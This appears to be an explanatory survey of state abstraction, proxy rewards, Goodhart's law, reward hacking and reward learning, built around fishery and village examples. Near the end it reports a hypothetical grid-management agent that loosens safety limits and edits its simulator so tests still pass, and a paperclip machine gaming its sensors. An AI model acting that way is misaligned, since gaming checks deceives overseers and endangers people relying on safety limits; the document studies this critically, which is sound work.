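Each condition implies all those below it, so conditions further down the table can allow coarser summaries. The strictest is bisimulation, which Hanna's lecture slides at the University of Wisconsin–Madison define as requiring merged states to have identical rewards and identical probabilities of leading to any other summary state. The detailed states that follow may differ. For example, a season that opens on a Monday and one that opens on a Thursday lead to different weekdays the next year but to the same stock, so merging them is a bisimulation.

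The merged fishery meets only the weakest condition, because moderate fishing is a best action in both states. It is the best action when the stock is healthy, and it ties for best when the stock has collapsed, since both actions then return 0. But the best return is 60 in the healthy state and 0 in the collapsed one, and averaging states with such different returns misleads the planner.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid world. Each state consists of the agent's x and y coordinates, a colour and a counter, and the colour and counter each have d possible values. Besides moving, the agent can advance the counter, for a fixed penalty of 1, or the colour, for a penalty that increases with the colour's current value. Neither action helps it reach the goal. A summary that preserves the return of every action can drop the counter but must keep the colour, because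 the colour affects the penalty for advancing it, even though the agent should never do so. A summary that preserves only the best action and its return can drop both, which reduces the number of states by a factor of 100 if d is 10. A summary that preserves only the best action can also drop the y coordinate, but standard planning on the remaining states gives a suboptimal policy.

### The cost of merging states that are nearly alike

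Exact matches are rare outside invented examples. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore study summaries that merge similar states. In one version, two states may share a summary if, for every action, their returns under optimal later behaviour differ by at most ε (epsilon). The value loss then has a limit:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

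Here $V^*(s)$ is the return from the detailed state $s$ under the best policy, and $V^{\phi}(s)$ is the true return from $s$ under the policy that looks best in the summary.

Averaging similar states introduces an error of up to ε at each step. With discounting, these errors add up to at most ε / (1 − γ) in the predicted return of any action. A planner may overrate one action and underrate another by that much, so the action it picks can be worse than the best by up to 2ε / (1 − γ). Because it may repeat the mistake at every step, the bound on its total loss is 2ε / (1 − γ)².

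With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is 200ε. In the merged fishery, the returns of moderate fishing are 60 and 0, so ε is 60 and the limit is 12,000. This limit is uninformative because even a catch of 10 every year forever returns only 100. To be informative, the limit requires ε to be below 0.5, or half a percent of that maximum return. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum return rises to 1,000 and ε must be below 0.05. A goal that gives more weight to distant rewards therefore needs a much more exact summary for the limit to be informative.

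A related bound covers states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, an approximate form of bisimulation. Abel reports that other researchers found a mistake in the original proof and also tightened the result. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the corrected version, where η (eta) is the largest permitted difference and $n$ is the number of summary states:

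$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\eta + 2\gamma(n-1)\eta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Rewards here range from 0 to 1. With 100 summary states, a discount factor of 0.9 and differences of at most one in a thousand, the limit on the loss is about 18, but no policy can earn a total discounted reward above 10. Errors that look negligible in a model of a fishery can therefore leave its designer without any guarantee.

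These are worst-case limits, and actual losses may be far smaller. In Abel's experiments, raising ε consistently reduced the number of summary states and increased the loss of value, but the value lost for a given reduction in states differed from task to task.

Adding detail to a summary can make some predictions worse. Suppose three bays yield 5, 10 and 0 tonnes, and each has one boat that could catch 6 tonnes elsewhere. A summary that merges the bays predicts the average, 5 tonnes, for each, so every boat leaves and the total catch is 18 tonnes. If the designer separates out the empty bay, the prediction for the other two rises to 7.5 tonnes and their boats stay. The prediction for the 5-tonne bay was exact and is now too high, so its boat catches 1 tonne less than it would have elsewhere. The total catch still rises to 21 tonnes, because the boat at the 10-tonne bay also stays.

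### How merging brings the past back in

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example with five states. In state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Taking action a next leads from 2a to state 3 with a reward of 0, but from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. If a designer merges 2a and 2b, the reward and next state for action a in the merged state depend on which action the agent took in state 1. No single reward value is correct for both cases, and averaging the two equally gives 0.5, which the agent never receives.

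The summarized process is no longer Markov, although the detailed one was. The merged fishery also loses this property, because full fishing earns 10 the first time the fleet does it and 0 after that. A goal that has a Markov reward over detailed states may therefore have none over simplified states.

Memory can sometimes recover the lost information. In the fishery, remembering whether the fleet has ever fished is enough to determine the state of the stock exactly. In a real sea, disease and warm winters also kill fish, so past catches would support only an estimate. Starre and colleagues treat learning from summaries as a case of partial observability and note that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad.

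Merging detailed states also distorts the data an agent learns from. The weights in the average depend on which detailed states the agent was in when it tried each action, and those depend on what came before. Suppose a manager who can't observe the stock tries moderate fishing for ten years and then full fishing for ten. The average catch is 6 under moderate fishing and 1 under full fishing, so moderate fishing looks better. If the manager starts with full fishing, the stock collapses by the second year, and the averages are 1 for full fishing and 0 for moderate fishing. Full fishing then looks better, even though the fishery and the summary are the same.

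Most guarantees for model-based learning assume that samples are independent, but samples gathered from merged states are not. Starre and colleagues replace the usual statistical inequality with one that allows for this dependence, and use it to extend the guarantee for R-MAX, an algorithm that treats little-tried actions as excellent until it has enough data on them. The extended guarantee requires merged states to have similar rewards and transitions, so it does not cover the manager who merged the healthy and collapsed states.

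### Why a safe summary depends on the goal

The merged fishery is dangerous only for some villages. With the same fish and the same data, a village whose discount factor is below 0.4 loses no value, because its best policy is full fishing, which is also the policy chosen from the summary. Dropping the weekday does no harm to a village that cares only about catches, but a village that wants no season to open on a Sunday needs the weekday to be kept in the state.

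No summary that merges different states works for every goal. For any two merged states, someone could want a different action in each. An agent that can't tell the states apart must act the same way in both, so it will fall short in at least one. Hanna writes in his slides that which properties a summary should have "depends on what 'irrelevant' means".

A designer needs to know the reward to choose a summary, but in practice people often write the reward in terms of an existing summary. Suppose a harbour office has logged only the total catch for thirty years. If the village later decides it cares how the catch was shared between large and small boats, it can't state that goal in terms of the log. A similar difficulty arises when a system revises the concepts used to state its goal.

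One precaution is to design the summary for several goals. The method of Walsh and colleagues solves a sample of tasks and keeps every feature that mattered in any of them. They acknowledge that these features may be insufficient if the sample is small or the new task is unusual. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops summaries with guarantees that hold across a distribution of tasks. With either approach, the designer doesn't need to know the exact goal but does need to know which goals are likely. If a village suddenly began to value something new, neither approach would necessarily cover the new goal.

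Finding a suitable summary can also be circular, because checking whether two states have the same best action and return normally requires solving the detailed problem first. Abel and colleagues remark that this defeats the purpose of abstraction. Bisimulation avoids solving the problem but requires an accurate model of the environment. Jong and Stone state in a presentation that discovering structure that allows abstraction is harder than learning a policy, and they propose finding it in easy problems and transferring it to hard ones. According to Abel, finding the summary that compresses a problem most is NP-hard.

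Abel wants a good summary to be easy to build, to speed up learning or planning, and to preserve a nearly optimal policy. He shows that any two of these are trivial to achieve. Leaving every state separate is easy and preserves the best policy, but saves no time. Merging all the states into one is also easy, and makes learning fast, but the resulting policy can be disastrous. Solving the full problem first and then merging states produces a small and accurate summary, but it has little use by then because the problem is already solved.

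### How small a good summary can be

None of this means that a complex system needs a complex summary. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, studies how few bits are enough to keep errors within a given limit. Abel applies it to state abstraction by trading compression against value. In a simple form, the designer minimises

$$\text{bits kept} + \beta \times \text{value loss}$$

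where β (beta) sets how many bits it is worth keeping to avoid one unit of loss. In the fishery, a summary that keeps only the stock scores 0.47, and one that keeps nothing scores 50β. Recording the stock is therefore worthwhile once β exceeds about 0.01. No value of β makes it worthwhile to record the weekday.

A related idea, value equivalence, is that a model is good enough if it gives the right returns for the policies under consideration, even if it describes the world poorly. By this test, if the two-state fishery table gives the right returns for moderate and full fishing, it is as good as a complete model of the sea for choosing between them.

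The bound on value loss also implies a limit on how large a summary needs to be. One type of summary that Abel lists divides the range of possible returns into intervals of width d and merges two states if, for every action, their optimal returns fall in the same interval. Merged states then differ by at most d, so d takes the place of ε in the bound. In a fishery with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound guarantees a value loss of 10 or less if d = 0.05. Returns run from 0 to 100, so there are about 2,000 intervals for each action and 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million combinations. The summary needs no more states than this even if the fishery has $2^{100}$ detailed states, because the limit depends only on the range of returns, the permitted loss, the discount factor and the number of actions.

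*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) extends this approach to environments where the whole history may matter and no situation ever recurs. Majeed argues that people plan well in such a world because they ignore almost everything irrelevant to the task. His method groups histories instead of states, and the resulting summary need not be Markov. Q-learning still converges if all the histories in a group have the same optimal return for each action. In one demonstration, he replaces a process that depends on its complete history with three summary states. Losing the Markov property therefore does not by itself make a summary unusable. The merged fishery fails because it combines situations with very different returns.

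The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of actions. With ten actions instead of two, the same intervals produce about $10^{33}$ combinations, more than the $2^{100}$ detailed states in the earlier example. Majeed addresses this by converting a choice among many actions into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions.

These results show that a small summary exists, but building it requires the optimal returns, which an agent facing a new problem doesn't have. Majeed offers his ideas for learning such summaries only as foundations for future algorithms. The small summary is also specific to one reward, so a village that changed its discount factor or adopted the Sunday rule would have to recalculate the returns and the groups based on them.

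## What happens when a system maximises a reward that leaves something out?

A summary tailored to one reward can support a nearly optimal policy for that reward and still serve people badly if the reward is only a proxy for what they want. Optimising a proxy often helps at first but does harm later.

### A village with ten workers

Suppose a village has ten workers, with a of them at sea and b maintaining the harbour, so a + b = 10. Its true utility is √a + √b, which means each extra worker in either job adds less than the one before. The reward counts only the workers at sea, as a stand-in for the catch.

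| At sea (the proxy) | At the harbour | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the village starts with two workers at sea, sending a third adds 0.32 to true utility through the catch and subtracts 0.18 through the harbour. True utility is highest when the workers are split five and five. Every move after that reduces it, and the last one adds 0.16 and subtracts 1. The proxy rises by 1 each time, so someone who watches only the proxy cannot tell the three helpful moves from the five harmful ones. If the village had started with six workers at sea, optimising the proxy would have reduced true utility from the first move.

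### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) generalises this case. In its model, people value many attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on shared resources, so raising one eventually means lowering another. A robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy score until it reaches the maximum, or indefinitely if there is no maximum.

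They first prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This argument depends on the attributes sharing resources. If the harbour had its own workers who couldn't fish, sending more boats out would not harm it.

Reaching the minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. The village with nobody at the harbour still has a utility of 3.16. The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation pushes true utility below any chosen level u:

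- The feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, whatever that utility is. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof starts with all feasible states that have a utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and raise one that the proxy counts. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state with a utility of at least u, so its utility is below u. A robot that fully maximises the proxy will also exceed the highest proxy score among those states, whatever algorithm it uses, and so will also reach a state with a utility below u.

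To see why the minimum matters, let a be the village's income and b its savings, which are negative when the village is in debt. The total a + b is still 10, but true utility is now $-2^{-a} - 2^{-b}$, which also has diminishing returns. Utility is highest, at about −0.06, when income and savings are both five. The proxy counts only income.

| Lowest savings possible | Final income | True utility |
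|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| −5 | 15 | −32 |
| −10 | 20 | −1,024 |

Diminishing returns also matter. If true utility were 2a + b, moving a unit from b to a would always raise it by 1, so a proxy that counted only a would never lead to a worse outcome. This case violates compactness, because a can grow without limit while the world stays both possible and desirable.

Maximising an incomplete reward can do harm even without diminishing returns, if each further gain in an attribute uses up more of a shared budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Utility is the sum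 of all four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at 1 on revenue and engagement quality and 7 on diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Moving to 5 on all four raises the total to 20. Continuing until the proxy is maximised leads to about 7.07 on revenue and engagement quality and 0 on the other two, which lowers the total to 14.1.

### Naming everything and weighing it wrongly

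A designer can list every attribute people value and still incur these losses, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They consider proxies that increase with every such attribute but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. When the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, maximising such a proxy can lead to any outcome on the frontier, where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. The result can therefore be as bad as the worst point on the frontier.

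In the village with ten workers, every division is on the frontier. The proxy 2a + b counts both jobs, but it is highest with everyone at sea, like the proxy that omitted the harbour. The proxy √a + ½√b also gives the harbour half its true weight, but it keeps the diminishing returns, so it is highest with eight workers at sea and two at the harbour, where true utility is 4.24. In this example, representing the diminishing returns matters more than getting the weight right.

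A proxy that is wrong about only a few states can also lead to a bad outcome. Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two railway switches and values three of the four settings correctly but rates the fourth, which causes a crash, as the best. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so a proxy could match human values on more than 99.9999% of them and still rate a crash highest. Testing a random sample of settings would probably miss the error, but a powerful optimiser would look for the highest-scoring setting, which is the one that causes the crash.

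These results show that catastrophic proxies exist but not how likely training is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. The railway proxy is correct everywhere except at the worst setting, which it rates highest. Training might rarely produce an error like this.

### Proxies that can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy reward is safe however it is optimised. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one available policy has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

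Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1.

| Reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | No | A higher proxy score never means fewer clean rooms |
| 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone scores above the bedroom and kitchen together |

A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

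The safe proxies stop being safe once the robot can act at random. For example, cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a true value of 2, but a value of only 1 under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen. A policy with a 60% chance of cleaning all three rooms and a 40% chance of cleaning none has an expected true value of 1.8 and an expected proxy value of 1.2, so the proxy gives the worse policy the higher value.

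Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens for every proxy except two uninteresting kinds: those that give all policies the same return, and those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does. If a proxy of neither kind were unhackable, some policy would be best by both rewards and another worst by both. An agent could follow the best policy with probability λ (lambda) and the worst one otherwise, and raising λ would raise both returns. Any other policy would tie with one of these mixtures by the true reward and with one by the proxy. If those two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would rank above the policy by one reward and below it by the other, which would make the proxy hackable. The two mixtures would therefore always have to be the same, so both rewards would rank all policies alike and the proxy would be of the second kind after all.

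A different proof covers policies that choose action probabilities separately in each state. It is based on how often each policy takes each action in each state. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy doesn't help either.

For finite sets of policies, safe and useful proxies usually exist, as with the robot that doesn't act at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the exact condition, requiring that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward ranks the policies in one fixed order, in the reverse of that order, or all equally.

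Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task cannot be safe with respect to broad human values. They also call their definition of hackability strict, arguably too strict. It treats a proxy as hackable even if the loss is tiny, as with the 0.2 rooms lost by the randomising robot, or if no training process would find the relevant policy. In one of their examples, a dishwashing reward is hackable because some policy might solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, even though an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy.

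### Goodhart's law and extreme errors

Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law. In 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the law's familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

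Formal versions of Goodhart's law often treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and optimisation as choosing among options with very high scores. The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. They are vanishingly rare if the errors follow a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and much more common if the distribution is heavy-tailed.

Suppose the village chooses fishing plans by score. The true benefits follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares normal errors with the same standard deviation to heavy-tailed errors, which are never below 1 and exceed any larger number x with probability 1/x². In both cases, the errors are independent of the benefits.

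| Lowest score accepted | Average true benefit, normal errors | Average true benefit, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.07 |

When the errors are normally distributed, about half of any high score reflects a real benefit. When they are heavy-tailed, a score of 30 almost always comes from a huge error, and the plan the village chooses is barely better than a random one.

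*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. It also examines a common safeguard, a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new policy's behaviour has moved from the original policy's. If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence. For example, suppose that, because of an error, the original policy scores above a million once in a trillion attempts. Raising that chance to one in 100,000 need not change the true benefit, but it adds at least 10 to the average score with a divergence of only about 0.00015.

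Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. However, their guarantees of good outcomes also require the errors to be independent of true value, and they think the errors probably aren't independent in practice.

Later work separates harmless cases from harmful ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a third, benign case, in which optimising the proxy continues to help. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the proxy's error is independent of the true value. In its normally distributed scenario, the result is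 benign. In another, the true value follows an exponential distribution, so it is never negative, and the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true value. As the proxy rises, the expected true value falls towards zero, making the selected options worse than random ones.

Light tails don't remove the danger in the village with ten workers, because its losses come from the trade-off between the harbour and the catch rather than from extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues mention this kind of resource conflict as a separate reason why extreme optimisation can reduce true utility.

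### How much information a safe reward needs

A designer could try to prevent these failures by making the reward more detailed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum for how much detail is necessary when rewards depend only on outcomes. It defines a catastrophe as performance below some threshold between two baselines. The first is the best that a policy can do without any information about the environment or the goal. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, would fall over and do little harm. The second is the performance of a highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward unrelated to human preferences, which might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants.

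Their theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{1}{p}\, D(v \,\|\, q)$$

Here p is the highest chance of bringing about any one specific outcome, for an agent that knows its environment, averaged over possible environments. v is the threshold, and q is a number equal to or slightly above the average true reward from maximising an unrelated reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability q.

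The bound grows as 1/p because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. If each good outcome is possible in one in a million environments, the designer needs a list of about a million good outcomes to expect one that the agent can reach.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then maximises that reward perfectly. Which outcomes are possible must be independent of which are good. The most restrictive assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that 1,000 tonnes of cod is good gives no information about whether 1,001 tonnes is.

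Marklund and colleagues partly relax the last assumption by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this chance can still be tiny, because similar outcomes may all be possible or all be impossible.

The theorem's bound depends on quantities that nobody has measured, so we don't know whether it is prohibitive. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. If a broad group of outcomes such as "the fish stock is healthy" is reachable half the time, the minimum is 8 bits. For a software agent in a large business, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe reward might need millions or billions of outcomes.

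The same paper gives a more concrete example, in which an agent manages the software of an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded for fewer power cuts and for passing simulation tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could prohibit both actions after discovering them, but could not list every such strategy in advance.

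### Can several agents recover what one loses?

A designer could also divide the work among several agents with different rewards. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) study a designer who wants a particular output but can reward only coarse features of it. They ask when combining outputs from copies of the same model achieves something that no single reward could.

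Suppose a fisheries officer wants a list of five papers on fish biology and five on fishing law. The reward can use only a biology score and a law score. A specialised paper adds 1 to the score for its subject, while a general survey adds 0.6 to both. The desired list scores 5 on each subject, but ten surveys score 6 on each. A single agent rewarded for both subjects will therefore never produce the desired list, whatever weights the officer chooses. The officer can get that list by rewarding one agent only for biology and another only for law, then joining their lists of five papers.

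Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call this mechanism support expansion, because the combined output contains more kinds of content than either part. They identify two other mechanisms. In feasibility expansion, the combination is something no single agent could produce. For instance, keeping only papers that appear on both lists could remove references that each model invented. In binding set contraction, agents produce outputs at the limits of their abilities, and the combination falls within those limits.

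The paper proves that combining outputs can help only when at least one of these mechanisms is present, though having one does not guarantee that it helps. Stronger versions of the mechanisms give the exact conditions under which combining outputs helps. The paper also demonstrates all three mechanisms with language models in a small reference-listing task.

Several agents can therefore recover some distinctions that a coarse reward misses, but the designer still has to know which distinctions matter. In the example, if the officer also wanted papers on the village's history and neither score counted them, both agents would leave them out, so the combined list would lack them too.

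### Optimising less

If harm comes from pushing a proxy too far, a designer can limit the optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove that even when the designer can convey very little about the goal, some proxy combined with the right amount of optimisation does better than a policy chosen without information. They call this Goldilocks' Law, and it holds only if some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or keeping a policy close to an earlier one. The theorem doesn't specify where to stop. In the village with ten workers, the right stopping point is five at sea, but finding it requires the true utility that the proxy replaced.

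A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, chooses at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. If it chooses from the top tenth of all possible divisions of work in the village, allowing part-time jobs, it sends between nine and ten workers to sea, and average utility is 3.75. That is better than the maximiser's 3.16 but worse than the 4.22 from a random division. If it considers only the range the village has used before, say one to three workers at sea, the top tenth averages 4.37. A quantilizer is therefore more useful when the actions it chooses from are reasonable to begin with.

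For heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues suggest capping the reward instead, so that a single huge error can't outweigh everything else.

### Side effects and periodic correction

Penalties for side effects address omitted attributes more directly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility rises. But with two workers at sea and eight at the harbour, nobody else can fish if the harbour must stay constant, so the village also loses the improvement from 4.24 to 4.47. The penalty must also cover attributes that the designer never listed. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the overall state of the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

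People can also correct the robot by observing the result and giving it a new proxy at regular intervals. This has no guaranteed benefit if the robot may waste resources, since it could destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy. If it uses resources efficiently, people can name the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. For example, the proxy should count fishing when two workers are at sea, but harbour maintenance when seven are. Small steps like this guarantee improvement. If the robot also holds all other attributes constant, naming the most and least valuable attributes at each step leads to the best possible state.

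The guarantee holds only if people see the attributes they omitted and the robot does not interfere with corrections or change the world faster than people can respond. In the original fishery, one season of full fishing permanently collapses the stock, so an annual review would come too late.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more limited guarantee. It uses feedback to correct a proxy reward and proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the corrected proxy earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. The corrected proxy is therefore unhackable for those two policies, but it may still be hackable for others.

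### How contracts cope with omissions

Employers and business partners face the same problem when they write contracts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that contracts are routinely incomplete because people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through every situation takes a lot of effort. In 2019, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared incomplete contracts with the design of AI objectives.

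"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that incomplete contracts work because courts and social norms fill the gaps. If a village pays a skipper by the tonne, the contract may not mention nets abandoned on a reef. The skipper still knows that a judge might find him negligent and that his neighbours would object. A robot rewarded for each tonne has no such reason to protect the reef unless its designers give it a way to learn and follow those unwritten expectations.

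## Can the reward be learned instead of written?

Designers can replace the written reward with a reward model, a function learned from data about what people choose, say or do. In this way they can try to teach a machine unwritten rules, much as a skipper learns his village's rules by living there. Developers of large language models rely heavily on this method.

### Goals that nobody can write down

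Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, use the example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible to show why a complex goal is hard to write by hand. The goal takes one line of English, but the code has to count paperclips in some input. If that input is the sensor data, paperclips out of view aren't counted. The machine then does best by keeping its sensors pointed at the paperclips it has, and any change to the sensors can make the count wrong. If the input is the machine's own estimate of the world, the designers need to know in advance how that estimate will represent a paperclip.

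Chess and Go avoid both problems because their rules define what a position is and who has won. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove it's impossible to write rewards by hand in other domains, but they expect machines with complex goals to need learned rewards.

A reward can be learned from little data when people can recognise the behaviour they want. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without defining a backflip in code. They used about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better.

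### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn such judgements into rewards is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose two replies to a skipper's question have scores of 2.0 and 0.9. The difference is 1.1 and $e^{-1.1}$ is about 0.33, so the formula predicts that 1 / (1 + 0.33), or about 75%, of people will prefer the first reply. Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

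A reward model for text is usually a language model adapted to output a single number. The training loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. If people choose the first reply three times out of four, a score difference of 0 gives an average loss of 0.69, a difference of 1.1 gives 0.56 and a difference of 3 gives 0.80. The loss is lowest when the predicted share matches the observed one. A difference of 3 overstates the preference so much that its loss is higher than that of predicting an even split.

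Developers can then use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They can also generate n replies and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n sampling. In both cases, the reward model has to score replies that nobody has compared.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from what people do instead of asking them to compare options. It searches for a reward that would explain their behaviour. The result depends on how well they pursue their goals. For example, a skipper who sails in a gale could have any of these goals:

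| What he wants | How he plans | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| A large catch, despite the risk | Well | A faster boat |
| To get home safely | Badly, because he underestimates storms | A storm warning |
| To catch nothing | Backwards, choosing whatever serves his goal least | Staying in port |

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. In the paper, a "planner" is the rule that turns a person's reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One example is a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy.

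More observation doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the machine can predict all of the person's actions perfectly from the start. Whatever the machine does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward it can't rule out.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't identify a person's reward by preferring the simplest explanation of their behavior, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Since a planner and a reward together determine the policy, the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. In one, the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A realistic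 pair has to describe the person's goals and biases separately, which takes a longer program.

Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to the length of the code. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make the code for the right answer the shortest.

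Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planning, which observation can't supply. One such assumption might be that a skipper who regrets sailing in a gale misjudged the weather. People often agree about who is behaving irrationally, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Machines may therefore be able to learn human goals, but only after someone has chosen what to assume. The Bradley-Terry formula already includes one such assumption, that people make fewer mistakes when the options differ more in value.

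### What a comparison leaves out

That assumption fails when a large difference is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the score difference in the formula with

$$\eta + \beta\,(r_A - r_B)$$

where β (beta) measures how much attention the evaluator gives to the comparison and η (eta) is a default tendency, such as favouring the longer answer. Suppose villagers split evenly between two designs for a sea wall. The designs may be equally good, or one may have a serious flaw described in an appendix that nobody read. The Bradley-Terry formula treats both cases as a small difference in value.

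Xing shows that uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if the majority is right in every comparison. In this version of the example, options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0.

| Comparison | True difference | Share choosing the better option | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

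The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. Voters could easily see B's advantage over C but not A's, and the fit spreads the resulting inconsistency across all three pairs. Collecting more votes at the same rates would make the wrong ranking more certain. Xing also proves that if attention and defaults can vary freely between pairs, the same votes are consistent with any set of values. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result but applies to comparisons.

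A single comparison also carries very little information about how much better the chosen option is. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, so companies that collect comparisons could learn more by recording them. But judging angles is much simpler than judging advice, so these numbers may not apply to advice.

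### Preferences that no single score fits

A reward model converts a prompt and a reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that list. The embedding works like the summary states in the fishery, because replies with the same embedding must get the same score.

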